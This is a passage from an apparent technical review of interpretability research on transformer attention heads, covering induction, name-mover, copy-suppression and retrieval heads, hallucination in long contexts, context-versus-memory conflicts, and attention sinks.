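A larger λ closes more gates. The English-Russian subtitle model kept only 4 of its 48 encoder heads and lost 0.25 BLEU points from the full model's score of about 32. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. A model trained on news and other more complex text needed 10 heads to stay within 0.15 points of its full score. With 17 heads, the subtitle model still covered all the roles the researchers had identified. With fewer heads, roles moved to other heads, and some positional heads began to track grammar as well.

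This is good evidence that the identified roles matter for translation, but weaker evidence that the other heads did nothing useful before pruning. The encoder kept training during pruning, so the remaining heads could learn to replace the ones removed. Extra heads also seem to help during training. When Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with the same small number of heads, translation quality was lower than in the pruned models.

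The result most relevant to input focus comes from pruning heads throughout the translation model. The heads that connect the translation to the source sentence appeared to be the most important type, and those left after pruning were mostly in the upper layers. Chatbots usually have no separate heads for this, since the same heads attend to both the user's text and the model's own output.

### Induction heads on a repeated sequence

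Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads in models of many sizes, not just the very small ones in which Elhage and colleagues had found them. Suppose the text is "fork tulip nine desk fork". The words are random, so knowledge of English doesn't help with the next one. An induction head predicts "tulip" as follows:

1. At "tulip", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and adds the information "the token before me was fork" to the vector.
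2. At the second "fork", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, forms a query that matches keys containing this information. The key at "tulip" matches, so "tulip" gets most of the weight.
3. The head copies the identity of "tulip", which raises the score of "tulip" as the next token.
4. After the model has produced "tulip", the same steps lead it to "nine".

Olsson and colleagues count any head as an induction head if it shows this attention pattern and this copying on repeated random tokens, whatever the mechanism. In GPT-2, they saw evidence of a different mechanism, where an earlier head passes on the *position* of the first "fork" and the induction head attends to the next position.

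"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argued that induction heads may account for most *in-context learning*, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The researchers measured this as the difference in loss (the model's prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token. Across many models, the difference grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models showed neither change, as expected, because an induction head normally needs two layers. But when the researchers blended each token's key with the key of the token before it, one layer was enough to build an induction head, and one-layer models learned to use context too.

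Ablations showed directly that almost all in-context learning in small models without feed-forward layers came from the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they admit that another mechanism could have formed at the same time and produced some of the in-context learning.

Testing their claim requires comparing induction heads with other heads, as *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) does. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a simple comparison of this kind. After the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did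 little damage, so zeroing heads doesn't by itself explain the drop. But predicting these sequences depends on the skill that defines an induction head much more than predicting ordinary text does.

A model that relies heavily on its input can also make mistakes by copying from it. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. Predictions of repeated names improved, but the prediction got worse when "Mrs Potter" first appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. In extreme cases, such copying can keep a model in a loop.

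Larger models have induction heads that do more than repeat earlier text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-token test also followed a sentence across English, French and German by attending to the word that would come next in the other language. Another head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with a fruit or an animal. It put about 65% of its attention weight on earlier lines of the same type. Repeating text may be just the simplest case of what these heads do.

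*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study, helps explain why induction heads appear. It found that in a simplified transformer, only three dimensions of the parameter space account for the emergence of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples that time.

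### A circuit that chooses a name

Most of this work identifies heads one type at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead traced how heads work together on one small task in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

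The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, replacing activations with those from sentences that had three unrelated names. They found 26 heads in seven groups. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name is a repeat and record where it first occurred. (Two of these are induction heads, whose output here serves as a position marker.) At the end of the sentence, four *S-inhibition heads* read this record and change the queries of the *name movers*, three heads in the last few layers. As a result, the name movers attend less to "John" and put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary", whose name they copy into the output.

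Each link has its own evidence. Patching the S-inhibition heads shifted the name movers' attention back towards "John". When the researchers passed names directly through the name movers' matrices, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The more attention weight a name mover put on a name, the more it raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. For these heads on these sentences, attention weight is a good guide to what the model uses, so the weaker version of premise 1 holds here.

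Understanding the circuit also helped the researchers cause errors. The circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so they repeated the other name as well. In one example, the sentence "Mary had a good day" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A control sentence that mentioned John a third time instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. The input still contained all the relevant information, but one extra mention of the right answer made the model less accurate. Wang and colleagues note that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model in these cases, and that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

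The explanation is incomplete even for the original task. The circuit retained 87% of the score gap when every head outside it was mean-ablated, but a complete description should also predict what happens when parts of the circuit are missing. When the researchers searched for the worst combinations to remove, the circuit and the full model differed by as much as 3.09, almost the whole original gap. A preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium also found only a few heads with a direct effect on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. A high score for preferring one name over the other can also overstate how well the model does the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for GPT-2 small, probably because it checks the model's actual next token rather than comparing just two names.

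### Heads that suppress copying

Two heads in the name circuit worked against the task by attending to "Mary" and lowering that name's score. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained one of these heads in *Copy Suppression* (2023) by studying it on ordinary web text.

Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because that word has just occurred and models often repeat words from the context. A later attention head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". In this behavior, called *copy suppression*, the head puts a high weight on the word it makes less likely.

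They confirmed both parts of the mechanism in the head's matrices. In 95.7% of the vocabulary, a query for a predicted token matched the key of that same token better than any other. In 84.7%, the token that the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most. Then they removed everything the head did except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions shifted, relative to the shift from removing the head's direct effect altogether:

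share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression left / shift with the direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. This is unusually strong evidence for a head's role because it comes from general text rather than sentences built around one task. Overall, the head improves GPT-2 small's predictions, mostly by preventing unwarranted repetition, although it seemed only to do harm in the name task.

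### What happens when a head is missing

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the score gap fell by only 5%, although they had expected the removal to ruin the model's performance on the task. Other heads, which they named *backup name movers*, had taken over. Four of the eight they examined already behaved much like the originals, but the rest behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

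Copy suppression accounts for another part of the recovery. Without the name movers promoting "Mary", the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so their negative effect weakens. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two suppressing heads explain 39% of the compensation on this task. A researcher who saw only the 5% drop could wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Zero ablation can also lead researchers to overestimate a head's importance, since a large drop may come from the unnatural zero.

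Many heads can therefore do the same job. It is harder to show that several heads do a job only in combination, so that no single head makes sense alone. Researchers at Anthropic suspect that this happens, and their *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes a tool designed to allow for it. The tool learns a replacement for an attention layer in which each unit combines the attention patterns of several heads.

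### Explaining an attention score through features

All these studies describe what a head does in terms of tokens. But a vector in the middle of a model contains much more than the identity of its token, and a head may respond to any of that information. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks each vector down into *features*, directions that tend to represent one recognisable thing, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". A separate network called a sparse autoencoder learns these features from the model's activations.

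A raw attention score is a product of the two tokens' vectors with the head's query-key matrix W between them. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is also a sum, with one term for every pair:

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ)

Here fᵢ is a feature at the current token and aᵢ is its strength, while gⱼ is a feature at the earlier token and bⱼ is its strength. The exact formula also has terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture. For example, if a feature of strength 2 meets one of strength 3, and the head's matrix gives the pair a value of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Listing the largest terms shows why the head attends to a token.

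Kamath and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Several heads attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect when they kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed, which suggests that other heads had been compensating here too.

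Some heads respond to whether two things fit together. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. *Concordance heads* attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and *discordance heads* did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries flipped the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23" in a similar way. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. The heads' attention depends on facts that the model learned in training, so stored knowledge can influence where a head attends as well as what feed-forward layers add.

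The method explains attention scores before softmax, not the final attention weights, and the researchers still have to check by hand for competition from other tokens. They label heads by their role in the prompt under study and do not expect those labels to cover everything the heads do.

### One head, several jobs

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Anthropic, examines how well such labels hold up on a broad range of text. It presents a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across many texts and revisits a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to counting the characters in a line. The head does attend from one line break to the previous one, but it also connects the two halves of a split word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. These tasks seem unrelated, and the head's queries, keys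 and outputs form separate clusters for each. The behaviour on years was also narrower than it first appeared, since the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Another head's label was too narrow. Earlier work had found that it selected the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The researchers' best guess is that it has one general job, finding content the model has already marked as relevant and copying it, but they haven't been able to describe this precisely enough to test it. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on varied text rarely matches what one narrow task suggests. They also know of no confirmed case in a real language model of a job that only several heads together can explain.

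In a third case, the attended token is misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when it reached "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the vector at "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

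### Which heads accuracy depends on

Premise 2 is well supported for narrow tasks. Name movers copy a word from the input into the answer, induction heads do the same for repeated sequences, and interventions confirm that predictions depend on both. Predictions depend less on any particular head, since other heads can often replace it. Retrieval heads are the most closely related to the problem of misreported documents, since they often attend to the input token that the model is about to output.

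These results also complicate attempts to improve a model by raising attention. Increasing a name mover's attention to the right name should help the model produce it, but the same increase in a copy-suppressing head should make that name less likely. Anyone who wants to strengthen selected heads needs to know what they do in that model and on the kind of text it will process, and a label based on one set of test sentences is not enough to show this.

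## Heads that copy from the input and their competition with stored knowledge

The heads in the previous section copied names and repeated words, mostly in short texts. To report a long document correctly, a model has to do something similar across thousands of tokens. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for the heads responsible by checking which ones attend to the input token the model is about to output, and named these *retrieval heads*.

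### Finding a hidden sentence

The search used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text on other subjects and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One needle is a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco on a sunny day. Wu and colleagues checked that the models could not answer from stored knowledge, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

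While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token is part of the needle and the head's highest weight falls on that same token inside the needle. The head's score for one test is then:

retrieval score = needle tokens credited to the head / all tokens in the needle

A head that gets credit for 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers ran about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions for the needle. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. Even with this low threshold, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified in models from four families, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. Scores in a base model and in its further-trained versions had a correlation above 0.8, so later training for chat or for longer inputs mostly kept the same retrieval heads.

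The score uses only attention weights, so it cannot show whether a model needs these heads. Wu and colleagues therefore masked them and tested the models on new needles. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, pushed all models below 50 on the test, while masking 50 random heads did much less damage. With the highest-scoring heads masked, one model still wrote fluent English but produced a contextual hallucination. It answered that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to go to the beach, which is not what the text recommends.

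Wrong answers took three forms. In *incomplete retrieval*, the model gave only part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park. In *wrong extraction*, it reported some other part of the text. In *hallucination*, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, it made up an answer. Incomplete answers appeared first, when the researchers had masked only the strongest heads, and made-up answers became more common as they masked more heads.

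Unmasked models sometimes failed too, and those cases are better evidence for premise 4, that hallucinations coincide with lapses of attention. When a model extracted the wrong information, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. When it made up an answer, they attended mostly to the first token of the input, an attention sink.

The needle test is artificial, so Wu and colleagues also had a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters answer questions about news articles too recent to be in its training data. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by 9.2 and 23.1 points in two comparisons, and masking random heads made no significant difference.

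Wu and colleagues then tested the model on three sets of questions that require knowledge or reasoning, including school mathematics problems. When the model reasoned step by step, masking retrieval heads greatly reduced its accuracy, and its reasoning often left out important details from the question. When it had to answer at once, masking had little effect. They suggest that the model then answers from knowledge stored in its feed-forward layers. This can't be the whole explanation for the mathematics problems, because their numbers appear only in the question. Other heads may have retrieved information from the question, or the model's accuracy without intermediate steps may already have been too low for masking to reduce it much.

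### Different heads for different steps and tasks

Wu and colleagues found that 12 retrieval heads in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model copied something from every needle, while weaker ones responded only to particular phrases. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the heads separately at every generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 heads copied from the needle at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once.

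The Jaccard similarity between the heads active at each step and the 20 heads with the highest average scores averaged 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models. This measure divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. With 13 active heads and a fixed set of 20, it can reach at most 13/20 = 0.65, and 0.35 means that eight or nine of the active heads belong to the fixed set. For this model, a fixed list therefore includes most of the heads active at a typical step but misses about a third of them.

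To test whether the other heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran the model once at each step, noted which heads were copying from the needle, masked them and ran the step again. This hurt performance far more than masking the same average number of fixed or random heads. But the comparison favours the step-by-step set, because the researchers chose those heads for attending to the right token at that step. This method also masks more heads at steps where many are active. When they masked a growing number of these heads, up to seven of the fixed 20 took over, but accuracy still fell from 1 to 0 once they had masked 20.

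Heads can also retrieve information without copying it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, scored heads while the model read the question, before it wrote any of the answer. Each head's score was the share of attention that a question token put on whole relevant passages, averaged over the question's tokens. They needed only 70 examples, taken from questions about long chat histories.

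In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure were also among the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' score. Masking the question-based heads nearly eliminated the model's performance on the needle test, whereas masking the copying heads did much less harm. A head seems able to be essential for finding a sentence without copying its words. The list of heads to strengthen therefore depends heavily on how researchers search for them.

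Zhang and colleagues used the heads they had identified to pick the most relevant passages, and the model then answered from those passages alone. With Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model they tried, this raised accuracy on the chat histories from 28.1% with the full text to 48.6% with the ten best passages. The heads were even better at finding the evidence in a second task, checking claims about books, where their five best passages contained 94.6% of it. But the model's accuracy was 24.4% with those passages, compared with 25.2% with the whole book. Larger models did benefit from the selected passages on this task, so the small model probably had trouble reasoning over the evidence it was given.

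Lin and colleagues similarly used their step-by-step heads to choose passages for questions that require combining facts from several passages. With Llama-3.1-8B, passages chosen by these heads led to exactly correct answers 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.8% for fixed heads and 27.2% for random ones. The advantage over fixed heads was below two percentage points in three other models, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better, 42.8% to 38.4%.

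### Damage from removal and gains from strengthening

All of these gains came from showing the model less text, not from strengthening a head. The ablations show that models fail without their retrieval heads, which supports premise 2 for long documents, but they do not show that strengthening a head would make an intact model more accurate.

Doubling a retrieval head's output without changing its attention weights helps only when the head attends to the right token but the rest of the model outweighs what it copies. If the model already answers correctly, there is nothing to improve. If the head attends to the wrong passage, doubling its output also doubles that passage's contribution. If it attends to the first token, doubling adds little, because that token acts as an attention sink and carries little information. How often doubling helps therefore depends on whether models hallucinate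 because they fail to attend to the evidence or because they attend to it but fail to use it.

### Failing to read and failing to use

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) investigated this question for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. They analysed Llama-2-7B's responses in RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries in which human annotators marked the hallucinations, and assumed that the fetched documents were accurate.

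They devised two scores. The *external context score* is meant to measure how much a response draws on the document through a given head. For each generated token, it takes the 10% of document tokens with the highest weights in that head, averages their vectors, and compares the average with the vector of the generated token:

E = cos(average of xⱼ over the top 10% of document tokens, xₙ)

Here xⱼ and xₙ are vectors from the model's last layer, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The *parametric knowledge score* is meant to measure how much a feed-forward layer adds from stored knowledge. It turns the token's vector into next-token probabilities before and after the layer, as if the model stopped there, and measures how far apart they are:

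P = JSD(q(x_mid), q(x_new))

The function q converts a vector into probabilities. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms. If a feed-forward layer moves a model from an even split between "1932" and "2011" to 90% on one of them, the divergence is about 0.15, whichever year becomes more likely. Sun and colleagues average both scores over all tokens in a response.

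Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses the document less when it hallucinates. But 98% of heads are unlikely to carry facts from documents, since Wu and colleagues found retrieval behaviour in only 3% to 6%. The difference probably appears in so many heads because the score doesn't measure attention alone. Every head's score includes the same last-layer vector of the generated token. If a response stays close to the document, that vector may resemble document tokens in general, which would raise the score in almost every head, whether or not the head contributed. The gap did tend to be larger in heads whose output-value matrices copy tokens, with a correlation of 0.41, so similar wording doesn't entirely explain the result.

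The parametric score was higher for hallucinations, especially in the later layers. This score has a similar weakness, because a feed-forward layer can also change a prediction by processing what attention has brought in from the document. The paper also found lower scores when the model could have answered correctly without the document than when it hallucinated. This adds to the doubt, because a measure of stored knowledge might be expected to rise when the model has the relevant knowledge. In these cases, the right answer may already have been the leading prediction before the feed-forward layers acted, which left them little to change.

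To test for causation, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, in a separate test, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes made the truthful responses less probable, and by much more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers. This confirms that truthful responses depend on those components. It doesn't show that ordinary hallucinations arise in the same way, because the experiments disrupted correct responses rather than fixing wrong ones.

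The most direct evidence on whether models use the information they attend to comes from a smaller check by Sun and colleagues. They took responses in which Llama-2-7B had hallucinated, split each document into short passages, and found the passage with the highest average attention while the model wrote the false part. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this passage revealed the conflict with the response. The researchers conclude that the model mostly attends to the right information but loses it afterwards, perhaps because copy-suppressing heads weaken its influence, though they did not test that explanation.

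The 77.5% figure for the right passage could still include many reading failures. In the earlier bridge example, a head that attended to "2011" instead of "1932" would count as a success if both years were in the same passage. Heads can also put high weight on a passage without copying much from it. GPT-4o received a description of the conflict along with the passage, which may have made it more likely to report a connection.

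### Evidence that is encoded but missing from the answer

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, reached a similar conclusion without using attention weights. They gave models either 100 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier, or 30 documents and a question that only one document answered. At each layer, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict which pair or document held the answer from the vector of the last token in the prompt. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the vector contains information about where the answer is.

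The best layer's probe found the position almost perfectly for the identifiers, even for prompts that the model then answered incorrectly. The best probe for the documents was also right more often than the model, wherever the relevant document appeared. Lu and colleagues found this in all three models they tested and named it "know but don't tell".

The probe has an easier task than the model. It chooses one of 30 or 100 positions after training on labelled examples, whereas the model has to produce the answer itself. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document and using it correctly are different abilities. In the identifier task, the last vector could record that the answer is in pair 57 without containing any of the answer's characters. The model would still have to copy the answer one token at a time, and each step needs a head to attend to the right place. The probes therefore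 show that the model located the evidence, but a later lapse of attention could still have caused the wrong answer.

In a further test with 35 to 50 documents, the model tended to answer less accurately for positions that the probes could identify only in later layers. A model that locates the evidence late may have too few layers left to use it. It could equally be that some positions are harder, which would independently delay the probe and lower the accuracy.

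These results can be reconciled with Wu and colleagues' because the studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues tracked particular heads token by token and found that they attended to the wrong place when the model made up an answer. Sun and colleagues measured average attention to passages, and Lu and colleagues examined the information in a single vector before the answer began. A model can locate the right document, give its passage plenty of weight on average, and still fail to attend to the right word when writing the answer. Both kinds of failure probably occur, but none of these studies measures how often each occurs in ordinary use.

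### A repair that strengthens copying heads

Sun and colleagues combined their two scores into a hallucination detector, which subtracts the context scores of selected heads from the parametric scores of selected feed-forward layers:

H = α × (sum of P over selected layers) − β × (sum of E over selected heads)

The constants α and β set the balance between the context score and the parametric score. On RAGTruth, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, against 0.73 for the best of the 16 or so competing methods. The margin was wider on the Dolly dataset, at 0.79 against 0.71. A version that scores every token separately got 0.73 on RAGTruth with both scores, 0.72 with the context score alone and 0.70 with the parametric score alone, so the parametric score added little there.

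The researchers chose the heads and layers separately for each model and dataset, using 1 to 11 heads and 1 to 30 layers. They used 30 layers for Llama-3-8B, which has only 32, and this fits poorly with the idea that a few late layers cause the errors. Wang builds on the method in the preprint *SEReDeEP* (2025), but objects that the original scores depend too much on wording, so that two answers with the same meaning can get very different results. His replacement estimates the model's uncertainty about meaning from its internal vectors, and he reports detection 3% to 10% better than the original. Better detection does not show whether neglect of the document caused the errors.

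The repair, AARF ("Add Attention, Reduce FFN"), acts on the same components. When H exceeds a threshold for a token, AARF multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 and the output of the selected feed-forward layers by a number below 1. These numbers were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly. AARF does not shift attention between tokens, so it should work best when a head has already found the right information and the model loses it later, which Sun and colleagues believe is the usual case.

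GPT-4o compared answers from three Llama models with and without AARF. From its verdicts, the researchers conclude that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". This is weaker evidence than human annotation would have been, and the instructions told GPT-4o which answer came from AARF and which from the "Baseline", and discouraged it from declaring a tie. AARF also changes heads and feed-forward layers at once, so a better answer doesn't show that the stronger heads were responsible. GPT-4o judged only truthfulness, although cutting the output of several feed-forward layers to a fifth could easily affect other abilities. AARF is therefore some evidence for the first half of premise 5, that correcting the weights reduces errors, though it changes outputs rather than weights. The comparison doesn't test the second half, that the correction does no other harm.

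### When the document contradicts stored knowledge

AARF treats copying heads and feed-forward layers as competing. Other researchers found similar competition among the heads themselves. They gave models a false statement, such as a wrong capital for a country, and asked them to complete the same sentence again, which the models could do by repeating the statement or by answering from stored knowledge. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), rescaling the output of a single "memory head" raised the share of answers taken from the context by 60% on capitals. The same change failed on a more varied set of facts, such as which company developed a computer chip, and produced more invalid answers. The head's matrices encoded mainly geography.

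*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) extended the approach to groups of heads. It used path patching to rank heads by their effect on each answer, labelled them memory heads or context heads, and removed one group to favour the other. This assumes that each head keeps the same role.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many heads do not consistently favor either the context or stored knowledge. They tested a Gemma model on questions about capital cities, where the context was either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph arguing for the false answer. In the single-sentence case, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer, by 0.11 to 0.18. With the paragraph, removing two of these heads lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13. The different input had switched these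 two heads from favoring stored knowledge to favoring the context.

Interventions that worked individually also interfered with each other. In the paragraph case, the probability of the stored answer was 0.03 in the unchanged model. Removing the most useful head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing a head in an early layer changes what later heads receive, and some of them then behave differently. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a later study of factual recall, takes these findings to mean that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either the input or its stored knowledge.

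Li and colleagues also analysed a small theoretical model, which shows how one head can serve both sources. Its second-layer head can copy a word from the context, as an induction head does, or turn the subject of a fact into the stored answer. Let a be the head's attention score for the context's word and b its score for the subject. Let c and d be the strengths with which its output-value matrices convert each into an answer. Softmax makes the attention weights proportional to e to the power of the scores, so the model gives the context's answer if

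eᵃ × c > eᵇ × d

and the stored answer if the right side is larger. With a = 2, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 3, the head gives the context's word about 2.7 times as much attention as the subject. The two sides are 7.4 and 8.2, however, and the stored answer wins. Raising a from 2 to 2.2 would be enough to reverse this. In a case like this, more attention to the context does change the answer, although the original weights gave no sign that the context was being neglected.

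Something similar happens in a real model, GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examined two of its heads that move a country's name to the end of the sentence, where the model has to name the capital. When the researchers passed country names through the output-value matrices of one of these heads, the right capitals appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens, so this head stores some facts as well as moving information. The usual split, in which heads copy from the input and feed-forward layers supply stored knowledge, still roughly holds, even in models that process images. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that a few heads in the upper layers of such models favoured what the image showed, while feed-forward layers reinforced stored knowledge.

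Li and colleagues designed an intervention, JuICE, to account for heads whose effect reverses between types of conflict. It selects only heads whose effect has the same direction in every type, usually about five. It then runs the model twice, saving these heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. Because the copies come from an unmodified run, adding one can't distort the next. The table gives average accuracy on five datasets where the correct answer is the one the context supports.

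| Model | Unchanged | Instruction in the prompt | Removing memory heads | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 45.0% | 47.4% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.9% | 39.5% | 51.9% | 66.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.4% | 46.9% | 55.6% | 66.8% |

This is better evidence than AARF's that strengthening selected heads can make a model follow its input, because the researchers checked the answers against a known target. Some of the datasets are unusual, such as one that asks for proverbs with altered endings. The one closest to normal document use pairs questions with passages in which the original answer has been replaced by a different one. On that dataset, JuICE raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 18.5% to 35.3%, so the model still failed to give the passage's answer about two-thirds of the time.

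Stored knowledge also competes more strongly when the fact is well known. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models in situations that explicitly involved both the context and the stored answer, and all of them followed the context less often for well-known facts. A Llama model followed it in 84.6% of cases for the facts it was least certain of and in 53.8% for those it was most certain of. This resistance protects a model against a false document but hurts it when the world has changed since training. *Task Matters* (2025) argues against a fixed preference for either source, after finding that blindly following the context can be especially harmful when language models are used to evaluate other text.

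## Attention to uninformative tokens and in long inputs

A head's weights sum to one, so if relevant tokens get too little weight (premise 3), other tokens get too much. In a typical language model, much of the weight goes to the first token of the text, which is often only a marker for where the text begins. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that this token takes 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model. All other tokens share the remaining weight, and a long document can contain tens of thousands of them.

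Experiments that removed the first token show why it is risky to try to improve focus by moving that token's attention weight to the document.

### Text that breaks down without its first tokens

A program that runs a transformer usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so the model doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the text, and one way to limit it is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is e to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

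| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Without the first tokens, the model could hardly predict the text. Keeping the first four tokens in place of four recent ones solved the problem. Replacing the book's opening words with line breaks worked nearly as well, so the model needed tokens at those positions but not those particular words. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks.

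The same thing happened when chat models were given a continuous stream of school science questions. Llama-2-70B answered 91.3% of the easier questions correctly when it got them one at a time. In the stream, it answered 0.1% correctly with only the recent tokens and 91.4% with the first four as well. Removing the first tokens affected some other models much less. It raised perplexity from about 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B, compared with about 10 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B.

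Removing the first token does damage because softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the first token and 0.05 on a relevant word. Without the first token, every other weight becomes five times as large, so the relevant word gets 0.25. The head now focuses more on the relevant word, but it also adds a large vector to the residual stream where it used to add almost nothing, and the same happens in many other heads at once.

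Keeping the first tokens in the cache restores fluency, but not the information in tokens that have been dropped. StreamingLLM, the method Xiao and colleagues developed, kept perplexity stable over 4 million tokens, but the model could use only the most recent part of the text. A user who asked about a book chapter no longer in the cache might get a fluent answer that isn't based on the book.

### Why sinks form

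Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that in Llama-3-8B, the first token's key vector points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, which gives it high attention scores. The first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it copies very little, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found for the separator token in BERT.

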